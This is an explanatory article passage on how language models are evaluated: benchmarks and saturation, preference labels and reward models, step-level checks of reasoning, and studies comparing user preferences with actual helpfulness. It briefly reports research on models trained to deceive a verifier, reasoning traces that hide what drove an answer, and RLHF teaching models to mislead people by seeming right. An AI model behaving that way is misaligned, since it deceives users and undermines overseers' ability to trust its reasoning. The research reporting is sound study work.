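# Evaluating whether language models serve users' reasoning

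## What correctness scores and preference labels measure

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them for things such as homework, programming and medical questions. Developers mostly evaluate these models by counting how often they correctly answer questions with known answers, or by asking people which of two responses they like better.

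Correctness scores and preference labels evaluate only the model's response. Someone who asks for help may want only an answer, but they may also want to understand the problem or be able to solve the next one alone. Researchers in education, psychology and computer science have begun to study whether models help with these goals, using their own methods.

In an invented example, a student stuck on homework types "What is 2/3 + 1/4?" One chatbot gives the full solution, rewriting the fractions as 8/12 and 3/12 and adding them to get 11/12. Another gives a hint, pointing out that thirds and quarters are pieces of different sizes and asking what size of piece the student could cut both into. Both replies are accurate, and which is better depends on what the evaluator measures.

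### Correctness benchmarks

A correctness benchmark consists of a fixed set of questions, an answer key and a rule for comparing the model's output with the key. The score is the percentage of questions for which the output matches the key. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 72. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a project that ran many models through the same tests, scored GSM8K by exact match, so a model that gives 72 as its final answer gets the point regardless of the quality of its working.

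Even a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions depends partly on the format of the test. MMLU, another standard benchmark, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model from Meta, on 396 of these questions. In one version of the test, the model could reply only with the letter of an option, a common format on leaderboards. In another, it could write freely, and GPT-4o then extracted the answer from the text. People also answered the same questions in conversation with the two models. The letter-only scores differed from the accuracy those people reached by an average of 21 percentage points, and the free-text scores by 10.

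Scores also have sampling error, because a test includes only some of the questions that someone could have written. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 95% on 1,000 questions, that is 0.7 percentage points, so it is hard to tell two models apart when their scores differ by one point.

This matters more as scores bunch near the top. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score observed. For 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap, then converted the result into an index that approaches 1 as the gap vanishes. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 benchmarks, a level they class as high or very high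 saturation.

The estimate that about half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the formula counts questions. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions in each test with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the comparison. Take a 1,000-question test on which the best model scores 97% and the fifth 95%. Their formula gives an index of about 0.85, which counts as high saturation. With all 1,000 questions counted, the index would be about 0.005, and the two-point gap would pass an ordinary significance test. When they compared the two settings, the ordering of benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. The ordering therefore seems more reliable than the estimate that about half are saturated.

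MMLU and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, were both hard for the models of a few years ago. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models now score above 90 on MMLU, MATH-500 shows a similar pattern, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report neither. High scores may not be the only reason for leaving a test out, since a developer can also drop one because of cost or an unflattering result. Models often reach high scores on new benchmarks quickly. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) covers 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. At least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them, and 23 of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025.

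Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation, with scores near the ceiling, may simply mean that models have mastered the task, if the test was valid. But it makes the score less useful for comparing models. Any leading model can add 2/3 and 1/4, so a correctness score doesn't help the student's teacher choose between them.

### Preference labels and what developers do with them

A preference label records that a person, or a model standing in for one, chose one response over another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training method of that name, describes how companies collect these labels. A labeler reads a conversation and two candidate responses, then marks which response is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have an even number of points so that labelers cannot declare a tie. Developers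 then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was preferred.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference labels for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

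From such pairs developers train a reward model, a model that predicts which response people would choose. It gives every response a single number, r, and turns the difference between two numbers into a probability with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the full solution to the fraction problem scores 2 and the hint scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks the full solution is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the last stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then shifts the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If labelers usually pick full solutions over hints, the finished chatbot will tend to give full solutions.

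The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change its predictions. A label therefore doesn't show whether either response was good. Lambert makes the same point about the "chosen" response, which is better than the alternative on the screen, though both may be wrong. Labelers can also err in a particular direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even in a wrong answer.

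OpenAI's contractors also had to infer what the writer of a prompt wanted, because they had not written most of the prompts they judged. A labeler who reads "What is 2/3 + 1/4?" can't tell whether it came from a child with an upcoming test or a cook combining two measures of flour.

Public leaderboards close that gap, since the person who asks the question also votes. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). A visitor types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, continues the conversation if needed, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. The same Bradley–Terry formula converts the votes into a ranking, but it scores each model rather than each response. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users,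 and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined whether the meaning of such votes changes over time, using 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and only pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. By contrast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose. Their data included tags for things like difficulty and language but not the text of the prompts, so harder questions may account for part of the rise. Whatever the cause, a choice between two responses looks like a steadier measurement than a verdict on whether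 a response is acceptable.

### Why developers rely on the two scores

Part of the reason is that fixed tests are inexpensive and reproducible, which Chiang and colleagues grant even though they built Arena because they found such tests too narrow. Anyone can run the same 1,000 problems on a new model and compare the results without recruiting participants.

Preference labels can be collected for the many requests that have no answer key, such as a poem or a difficult email. Picking the better of two responses is also much easier than writing a good one. Chiang and colleagues found that the choices of Arena's crowd voters agreed well with those of expert raters. These voters are unpaid, while Lambert puts the price of a fairly small contract with a data company at about $500,000.

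Relying on preferences also has a moral advantage, because it respects what people say they want. The cook with the flour wants 11/12 of a cup, and a hint about common denominators would be a nuisance. An evaluator who marks down the response a user chose is claiming to know the user's interests better than the user does. That claim seems hard to defend for a competent adult with a one-off task. It is easier to defend for the student, who wants to finish the homework tonight but presumably also wants to pass the course, because a vote cast tonight may record only the first wish.

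### The test the next day

If the teacher sets 3/5 + 1/4 the next morning, without a chatbot available, a student who copied 11/12 from the full solution may not know how to begin. A student who used the hint to work out that the fractions could be written in twelfths has a method to try again, and may well get 17/20.

The three measures give different results for the two chatbots. They tie on correctness, because both models would produce 11/12 if asked for the answer. (An exact-match rule applied to the hint itself would give it zero.) The student, tired and wanting to be done, votes for the full solution. The test result favours the hint. Other students could produce different results, since some learn a good deal from a worked solution and some get stuck on a hint and give up. Only experiments can settle how often preferences and benefits diverge.

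Learning researchers have long distinguished performance from learning. *Learning Versus Performance*, a 2015 review by the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork, uses "performance" for what a person can do during practice or just after it, and "learning" for the lasting change in knowledge or skill that shows up later, including on new problems (transfer). The two can move in opposite directions. For instance, spreading practice over several days can make people do worse while they practise but remember more afterwards. A good result with the chatbot open is performance, and showing that the user learned would take a later test.

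Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an external tool, as people do when they write a shopping list. This usually does no harm, but it defeats the purpose when the person is supposed to be practicing that work. Scaffolding is help, such as hints and questions, that leaves the reasoning to the learner. The full solution makes offloading easy but doesn't force it, and the hint is an attempt at scaffolding.

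### Four things an evaluation can target

Much confusion about whether a model "helps people reason" comes from treating the following four targets as one.

| Target | In the fraction case | Kind of study |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the model's reasoning | Is every line of the worked solution valid? | Step-level evaluation, in which people or models grade each written step |
| Assisted performance | Does the student get 2/3 + 1/4 right with the chatbot open? | Experiments that compare people who have a model with people who don't |
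| Unaided performance | Does the student get 3/5 + 1/4 right the next day, alone? | Laboratory experiments and school trials with a later test, without the model |
| The way the person reasoned | Did the student look for a common denominator, or copy? | Process measures, such as messages, timing, skipped problems and spoken thoughts |

A good result on one target is weak evidence about the next. Chang and colleagues had people answer some questions alone and others with a chatbot, to compare the person alone, the model alone and the two together on the same material. In the free-text format, GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points on average without a person involved, but by less than 10 when people used the models.

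Researchers have also tended to study these targets separately. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Mothilal, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) reviewed 258 papers on language models from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. They found that machine-learning researchers check a model's reasoning mainly on benchmark datasets, while researchers who study users often judge it by how useful people say it was. Neither method measures how well the student will do the next morning.

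Experiments on assisted and unaided performance need a comparator, an alternative to using the model, such as practice without it. Researchers usually report the results as an effect size and a 95% confidence interval. The effect size is the size of a difference, often calculated as the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), so 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. The 95% confidence interval is a range around such an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

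How a person reasoned is the hardest of the four to observe, and a test score may not show it. Two students may both give the answer 17/20, one because she saw why the pieces had to be the same size and the other because he had memorised a rule for multiplying across. Another fraction problem on the same test wouldn't reveal this difference, but a recording of each student thinking aloud might.

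## Tests of a model's reasoning steps

A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a solution whose errors cancel out. Suppose a 40-dollar shirt is 25 percent off and shipping costs 2 dollars, for a total of 32 dollars. A model takes off 12 dollars instead of 10, misreads the shipping as 4 dollars, and still gets 32. A student who copied the working would wrongly learn that 25 percent of 40 is 12.

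Step-level evaluation can catch such cases because it checks every step of the model's written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace.

### From a solution to a score

An evaluator first splits the solution into steps and then labels each one. The shirt solution has four:

| Step | What the model wrote | Right value | Does it follow from the problem and the earlier steps? |
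|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 percent of 40 is 12 | 10 | No |
| 2 | 40 − 12 = 28 | 30 | Yes |
| 3 | Shipping is 4 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 28 + 4 = 32 | 32 | Yes |

Splitting solutions into steps is hard because models lay out their work differently. For *ProcessBench*, a test set of mathematics solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some models put a line break after every fragment while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. They had a language model insert new breaks so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning, and dropped any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

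Another problem is that evaluators can label the same step differently. Step 2 does the subtraction correctly but uses the wrong discount. An evaluator who checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones would accept two of the four steps, while one who compares each number with the right value would accept only the last. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only for the first error, which here is step 1, so the misread shipping cost doesn't affect the score.

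*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, defines two scores for the model that wrote the solutions:

- The step validity rate is the share of valid steps in each solution, averaged over all solutions.
- The verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is valid.

Judged by the last column of the table, the shirt solution gets 50% on the first score and zero on the second. The gap between the two scores grows as solutions get longer. If each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of being valid, all ten would be valid about 60% of the time. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

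Other scores measure how well a checker (a person or program) finds errors in a finished solution. Step accuracy is the share of steps that the checker labels correctly. First-error accuracy is the share of solutions in which it correctly identifies the first error.

### People, trained scorers and model judges

Even experts find it hard to check reasoning steps. The ProcessBench solutions came from twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families, and the problems ranged from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, who hesitated so much over the harder problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more joined when they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. The remaining 3,400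 are only those that experts could agree on, so checkers may do worse on unfiltered solutions.

Because expert labels are expensive, developers train models, usually called process reward models, to score steps. These learn from labels on steps rather than the preference labels used to train ordinary reward models. Some developers generate the step labels automatically, as was done for a scorer called Math-Shepherd. A model continues from a given step many times, and the step's label depends on how often the continuations reach the right answer. From the incorrect step "25 percent of 40 is 12", most continuations would add the true shipping cost and reach the wrong answer, 30, which counts against the step. But one that misread the shipping as 4 would reach the right answer, 32, and count in the step's favour. Zheng and colleagues warn that such lucky endings can make the labels unreliable,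 especially on hard problems.

The alternative is a model judge, a general language model with written instructions for finding errors. The instructions in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), for example, tell the judge to find the earliest flawed step even if the final answer is right, and to count guesses and skipped steps as flaws, along with mistakes in logic or arithmetic.

ProcessBench compares these kinds of checker by the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the checker finds the first error, and the share of sound solutions that it passes. A checker that passes every solution scores zero because it finds no errors.

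| Checker (all from 2024 or earlier) | Type | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Scorer trained on automatic labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Scorer trained on human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Model judge | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | Model judge | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

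The scorer trained on human labels did much better than Math-Shepherd, but the two started from different language models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. The best checker was OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering. Zheng and colleagues suggest that checkers benefit from working through a solution before giving a verdict.

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) examined which errors checkers miss. They had GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions, which gave 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases by hand and approved over 92% of the changes. PRMBench has three categories: simplicity (redundant or circular steps), soundness (problems such as false statements and contradictions), and sensitivity (missing conditions and subtle traps). The shirt errors would fall under soundness. The best checkers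 scored 68.8 overall, against 83.8 for people and 50 for random labelling. On soundness alone, the best checker scored 73.9 and people scored 84.3. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make themselves, so the scores are better for comparing checkers than for predicting how many real errors they would catch.

Many of the trained scorers approved too many incorrect steps. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the incorrect ones. Step accuracy can hide this bias. A PRMBench solution averages 13.4 steps, of which about 2.1 contain errors, so a checker that approved every step would be right roughly 84% of the time. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 600 PRMBench items. Their step accuracy ranged from 70% to 82%, which is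 no better than approving every step. First-error accuracy, which ranged from 58% to 66%, is more informative because a checker that approved everything would never find an error.

Developers often judge a step scorer by another test, in which the scorer picks one of several solutions a model wrote to each problem and the developers check its final answer. Song and colleagues tested seven scorers this way, with eight solutions per problem, and found almost no relation between a scorer's success and its PRMBench score. Math-Shepherd did worse than random on PRMBench, at 47.0, but picked right answers slightly more often than a scorer that got 65.5. All seven picked right answers at similar rates, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. Still, a scorer can evidently be good at choosing right answers without being good at finding wrong steps.

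Before model judges became common, researchers also tried formulas. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 of them. One converts each step hᵢ and each sentence sⱼ of the problem into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and scores the step by its closest match:

alignment of step i = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. "Shipping is 4 dollars" closely resembles the problem's sentence about shipping, so it would probably score well. Another formula uses a model's estimate of the chance that a step contradicts the problem, and seems more likely to catch the misreading.

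Golovneva and colleagues compared the formulas' scores with labels from five expert judges. For the type of error it detected best in GSM8K solutions, the best formula would rank a flawed solution below an unflawed one about 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. The formulas did much better on most sets of errors that the researchers had planted. A cutoff that separated good from bad solutions on one dataset could flag nearly everything on another, so it is hard to set a general pass mark.

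### Right answers with wrong steps

On hard problems, models often reach correct answers through flawed working. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, the experts found an error in 3.5% of those for GSM8K and 18.8% of those for MATH, a set of competition problems. For the two olympiad-level sets, they found errors in 32.2% and 51.8%. *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning about a supplied text, instead reports how often flawed traces reach the right answer. Of the traces with at least one step that the text did not support, 49.5% did. In some of these, the model relied on a fact from its training rather than the text, and the fact happened to be true. In others, it made an error and later corrected it.

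A corrected error is much less serious than the errors in the shirt solution. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorted 24 traces with a correct answer and at least one error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory attempt or the model repaired it. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven, it was a calculation slip that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two had a serious failure in the argument for the answer. With so few traces, the proportions are very uncertain, but they suggest that counts of "correct answer, wrong step" overstate how often a model is right by luck.

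The serious cases are also hard to find automatically. *EngTrace* (2025) combined an arithmetic checker with a model judge on engineering problems. Together they caught fewer than half of the flawed steps in correct answers.

Nwadike and colleagues argue from such findings that accuracy alone doesn't establish how a model reasoned, because very different ways of reaching the answers can produce the same score. A model may recall an answer it has seen, or rely on a strong association between words. For example, it needs only memory to name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, as one MMLU question requires. Even in arithmetic, a model trained on 10,000 problems of one kind may solve the next by doing little more than filling in a familiar pattern. Nwadike and colleagues would therefore grade claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them. A correct answer alone is the weakest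 evidence, a displayed but unchecked trace is a little better, and a trace with verified steps is better still. To verify the steps, they prefer mechanical checks, such as recomputing the arithmetic, to using a model as a judge.

Someone who only wants to buy the shirt may not care how the model got to 32. The steps matter for predicting the model's next answer, because its errors cancel only at this price. If it again took 30 percent off rather than 25 and read the shipping as 4 dollars, it would price a 60-dollar shirt at 46 dollars instead of 47.

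A model may get reasoning steps wrong because it is unsure of the answer. Ling and colleagues tested this by supplying the correct answer. First, four models checked PRMBench solutions with and without the answer. Of twelve comparisons, one for each model and error category, eleven showed no significant difference, and the twelfth difference was tiny. The models then wrote their own reasoning for 125 problems from each of four datasets, and the researchers scored it with ROSCOE formulas. Supplying the answer slightly lowered scores on GSM8K for all four models, had no consistent effect on two other datasets, and raised scores on CosmosQA, a set of commonsense questions about short texts. Ling and colleagues attribute the rise to the scoring, which compared each trace with material that included the correct option, so a model could score higher by repeating that option.

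They conclude that the flaws lie in the structure of the reasoning rather than in uncertainty about the answer. The results seem too indirect to support this. The first part measured how well models check other solutions, and the ROSCOE formulas largely measure similarity of wording. Neither method counted the invalid steps in solutions that the same model wrote with and without the answer. The experiment does show that giving a checker the answer key is not a reliable way to improve it.

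### Whether the written steps produced the answer

The main objection to step-level evaluation is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at the answer. A model could get 32 from a familiar pattern and then write steps that lead there. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model actually relied on, though ROSCOE and GRACE use the word to mean agreement with the problem or the supplied text. A trace can be faithful without being correct, or the reverse.

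Models can write reasoning to fit an answer. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers gave models a wrong answer and asked for a line of reasoning that a student might have followed to reach it. Some traces solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to reach the wrong answer. In one, the model derived 18 and then changed the calculation to get 36. Because the task required models to reach a given answer, this doesn't show how often they do the same when they are simply answering a question.

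*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that is closer to ordinary use. The researchers inserted hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning often didn't mention it. Nwadike and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which the model's answer often stayed the same after researchers shortened the reasoning or put errors into it.

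*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests demand too much. A trace can leave out one influence and still contain steps that affect the answer, and measured faithfulness can rise substantially under other tests. A more direct test is to change a step and see how the answer changes. If someone corrects the discount in the shirt solution from 12 to 10 and the model continues from there, it should now get 30 + 4 = 34 if it relies on its steps. If it still answers 32, the written discount probably played no part. Nwadike and colleagues propose reporting the share of such changes that have the expected effect.

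There is also a theoretical reason to think that written steps sometimes matter. A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it can't complete an arbitrarily long chain of dependent calculations before it starts to answer. Writing down intermediate results lets it build on them. The written steps are therefore less likely to be purely decorative on long problems, but this argument doesn't apply to the shirt problem, which is easy enough to solve without writing anything down.

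How much the objection matters depends on what someone uses the trace for. Developers who want to predict how the model will behave on other problems, or to watch for misconduct, need a faithful trace. A student who wants to learn percentages needs valid steps, and can learn from them even if the model got its answer some other way.

### Whether a person can follow the steps

The student also has to understand the steps, and step scores mostly don't measure that. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers studied one part of the problem, whether reasoning is "legible", meaning clear and easy to check. They found that training a model only to get grade-school mathematics problems right could make its solutions less legible.

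Their remedy was a game between models. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, learned both a helpful role, writing correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a deceptive role, writing incorrect ones that would fool it. As the models trained, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the deceptive ones less accurately. So writing for a weak checker helped human readers too, at least on simple mathematics. But the experiment tested whether people could judge if a solution was correct, which they can do without learning to solve the next problem.

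ProcessBench offers some incidental evidence on harder material. Annotators with doctoral-level training hesitated over a model's olympiad solutions until they had a reference solution. Most users, who have no reference solution, would presumably struggle more.

Some step-level measures come close to measuring readability. ROSCOE includes scores for grammar and for how predictable the wording is to another language model. PRMBench tests whether checkers notice redundant steps, which Song and colleagues say obscure the core of a problem. The trained scorers were especially poor at this, averaging 51.7 on simplicity, barely above the score for random labelling.

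Length is another rough indicator. Ling and colleagues also developed a method that combines five of a model's traces into one, keeping the steps that most of them share. On one olympiad-level set, this shortened GPT-5.4-nano's traces from about 40 steps to 7 and raised its accuracy from 44% to 63%. A seven-step solution is quicker to read but may leave out a step that a beginner needs. The study did not test either version on readers.

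Researchers disagree on whether the reader should matter when judging a model's reasoning. According to Mothilal and colleagues, some count a model's output as reasoning only if the model followed its stated steps, while others judge the output by how convincing people find it. The second standard takes account of the reader, but a convincing explanation can be wrong, and a reader who finds it convincing may not be able to use it.

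The full solution to 2/3 + 1/4 from the previous section would pass any of these step checks. But a student could agree with every line of it and still be stuck on 3/5 + 1/4, just as people can fail at a task when given a valid plan.

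## Comparing what people prefer with what helps them

To find out whether people prefer the responses that help them, researchers need to measure both how people judge a response and how well they do when they use it. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) measured both in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, using a website called Planorama where 126 people answered 300 multi-step questions using plans written by language models.

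### The Planorama experiment

Half of the questions were word problems from GSM8K, and half were trivia questions that take several lookups, such as where the first tsar was born. Balepur and colleagues started from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong without a plan, then corrected faulty ones by hand. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen2-72B and Llama 3 405B) each took about a quarter of the questions and wrote two plans per question. The plans set out steps but gave no answers. For the tsar question, the first step might be to find out who the first tsar was.

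Users read both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie. Whatever they picked, the site gave them one of the two plans at random and showed it one step at a time. They had a calculator for mathematics, a web search for trivia, and 180 seconds per question. The site recorded whether their first answer was right and how long they took. Users made 5,584 comparisons and worked through plans 4,388 times. A third of the users made no comparisons and did about as well as the rest, so choosing probably didn't affect the results.

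The random draw matters because people who choose different plans may also differ in ability. If strong solvers liked short plans, short plans would have high success rates even if they didn't help. The draw also shows how people do with plans they rejected. One person can't test both plans on the same question, because they would already know the answer the second time.

### Separating the plan from the person

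Each plan had only eight or nine users on average, so one plan could still get the better solvers by luck. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test questions together. In their version, every user has a skill θ, which the model estimates from all of that user's attempts. Every combination of question and plan has a difficulty β and a discriminability γ, which measures how sharply success depends on skill. The chance of a correct first answer is:

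P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(θ − β))

If a user has skill 0 and two plans for the same question both have discriminability 1, the user's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, with a plan of difficulty −0.5, and 38% with a plan of difficulty 0.5.

Suppose the harder plan happens to go to a stronger user, with skill 1. Her chance is also 62%, so the two plans would look equally good if we compared only raw success rates. The model can still distinguish the plans because it also uses her results on other questions, where she usually does better.

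Difficulty also enters a second formula, for the time that a correct answer takes:

expected log(time) = μ + γ(β − θ)

With a baseline μ of 3.5 and γ again at 1, the user with skill 0 would typically need about 20 seconds with the easier plan and 55 with the harder one. The researchers rescaled β and γ separately for the two formulas. They ignored how long failed attempts took, because a long attempt might mean either confusion or persistence. They counted the plan with the lower difficulty as more helpful. Simpler definitions of helpfulness, based on average accuracy or average time, led to the same conclusions.

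### How well preferences predicted success

The researchers tested several ways of guessing which plan was more helpful, including the users' majority vote and the scores of six reward models. They also had GPT-4o read both plans and judge between them. Separately, they had GPT-4o act as an agent and carry out each plan with similar tools, and they took the plan with which it did better as its guess.

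| Predictor | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o as agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, and no predictor reached 63%. With 150 questions in each column, the standard error is about four percentage points, so the users' votes were statistically no better than chance, but the agent's result on trivia was clearly better.

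These figures probably understate how well people can judge plans, because the data on which plan was more helpful are noisy. In the example above, with nine users of skill 0 on each plan, users of the better plan would be more accurate in only about 80% of experiments, and the two groups would tie in about 11%. If the true chances of success were 55% and 45%, users of the better plan would be more accurate in only about 58% of experiments. Timing data make it easier to identify the better plan, but even a perfect judge would have scored well below 100%.

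Another analysis avoids this problem. The site assigned plans at random, so some users got the plan they had picked and others got the one they had rejected. The two groups were about equally accurate and fast. This counts against the idea that people at least know what suits them personally. The same result could also occur if the two plans for a question were usually about equally good, though the agent's success on trivia suggests that some pairs did differ in quality.

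The reward models predicted what users liked with 53% to 67% accuracy. They predicted which plan helped the agent with only 35% to 43% accuracy, which is worse than chance, so a developer choosing plans for the agent would have done better to pick the ones the models scored lower. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody has repeated the experiment with current ones.

### Why people picked the less helpful plan

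Balepur and colleagues looked for surface features that predicted preferences. Users tended to pick plans with fewer and shorter steps. They also favoured plans that repeated words from the question on trivia, and repetitive wording, which may look well organised, on mathematics. These features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences, 37% to 58% of the variation in the preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models, and almost none of the variation in helpfulness. Preferring shorter plans wasn't always a mistake, since they helped somewhat on trivia.

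On 129 of the 300 questions, most users preferred the less helpful plan. One of these questions asks how many three-pointers a basketball player averages if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers in every game. One plan works with totals, subtracting 60 and 150 from 345 to leave 135 points, which is 45 three-pointers, or 3 a game. The other starts with her average of 23 points a game and subtracts 4 and 10 to leave 9 points, or 3 three-pointers. Most users preferred the first plan, but only 30% of those who got it were right on their first try, compared with 100% of those who got the second. Balepur and colleagues suggest that working with totals felt more familiar. The second plan also keeps the numbers small, which is easy to miss before doing the sums.

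Other flaws depended on the search tool. One question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand team. Users preferred a plan with a single search, but that search returned an irrelevant page for one of them. The plan with two smaller searches worked every time.

The researchers examined 100 failed attempts by users and the agent with the least helpful plans. Most failed because the user or agent carried out a correct step badly. One plan called for multiplying the number of letters in "Jessica" by a price of 2 dollars, but a user counted six letters instead of seven and got 12 instead of 14. A step-level evaluation would have passed that plan. However, the sample came only from unhelpful plans, so it can't show whether helpful ones prevent such slips.

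### Ratings and learning in a flashcard app

Planorama measured assisted performance, so it doesn't show whether anyone learned from the plans. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), compared preferences with a simple measure of learning. It studied keyword mnemonics, which link a new word to a similar-sounding one. For instance, "benevolent" sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind.

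Over three months, 45 students used a flashcard app to study vocabulary for the GRE, the graduate school admission exam. A version of Llama 2 had written two mnemonics for each word. Students who got a word wrong saw one of the mnemonics, rated it from 1 to 5, and kept seeing the word until they got it right. Students who got a word right saw both mnemonics and picked the one they thought was more useful for learning. The app also counted the turns each student needed to learn a word. This produced 2,684 preferences, inferred from the ratings, the choices and the number of turns.

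Students' ratings of mnemonics had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the number of turns they took to learn the words, which suggests they could not tell which mnemonics worked. The mnemonic with the higher rating was also the one that took fewer turns in 50.7% of 73 pairs, and the mnemonic students chose head-to-head took fewer turns in 40.7% of 59 pairs. The second figure is below 50% but compatible with chance, because its standard error is 6.5 percentage points.

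The result fits earlier findings that students misjudge which study strategies work. But the number of turns is a rough measure. It also depends on how hard the word is and how quickly the student learns, and this variation could hide a modest correlation. The count also stops once the student gets the word right, so it doesn't show whether the student still remembered it a week later.

### Training a model to win approval

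A user who picks the wrong plan loses a few minutes, but training a model on such choices could do more damage, because the model might learn to seem right instead of being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

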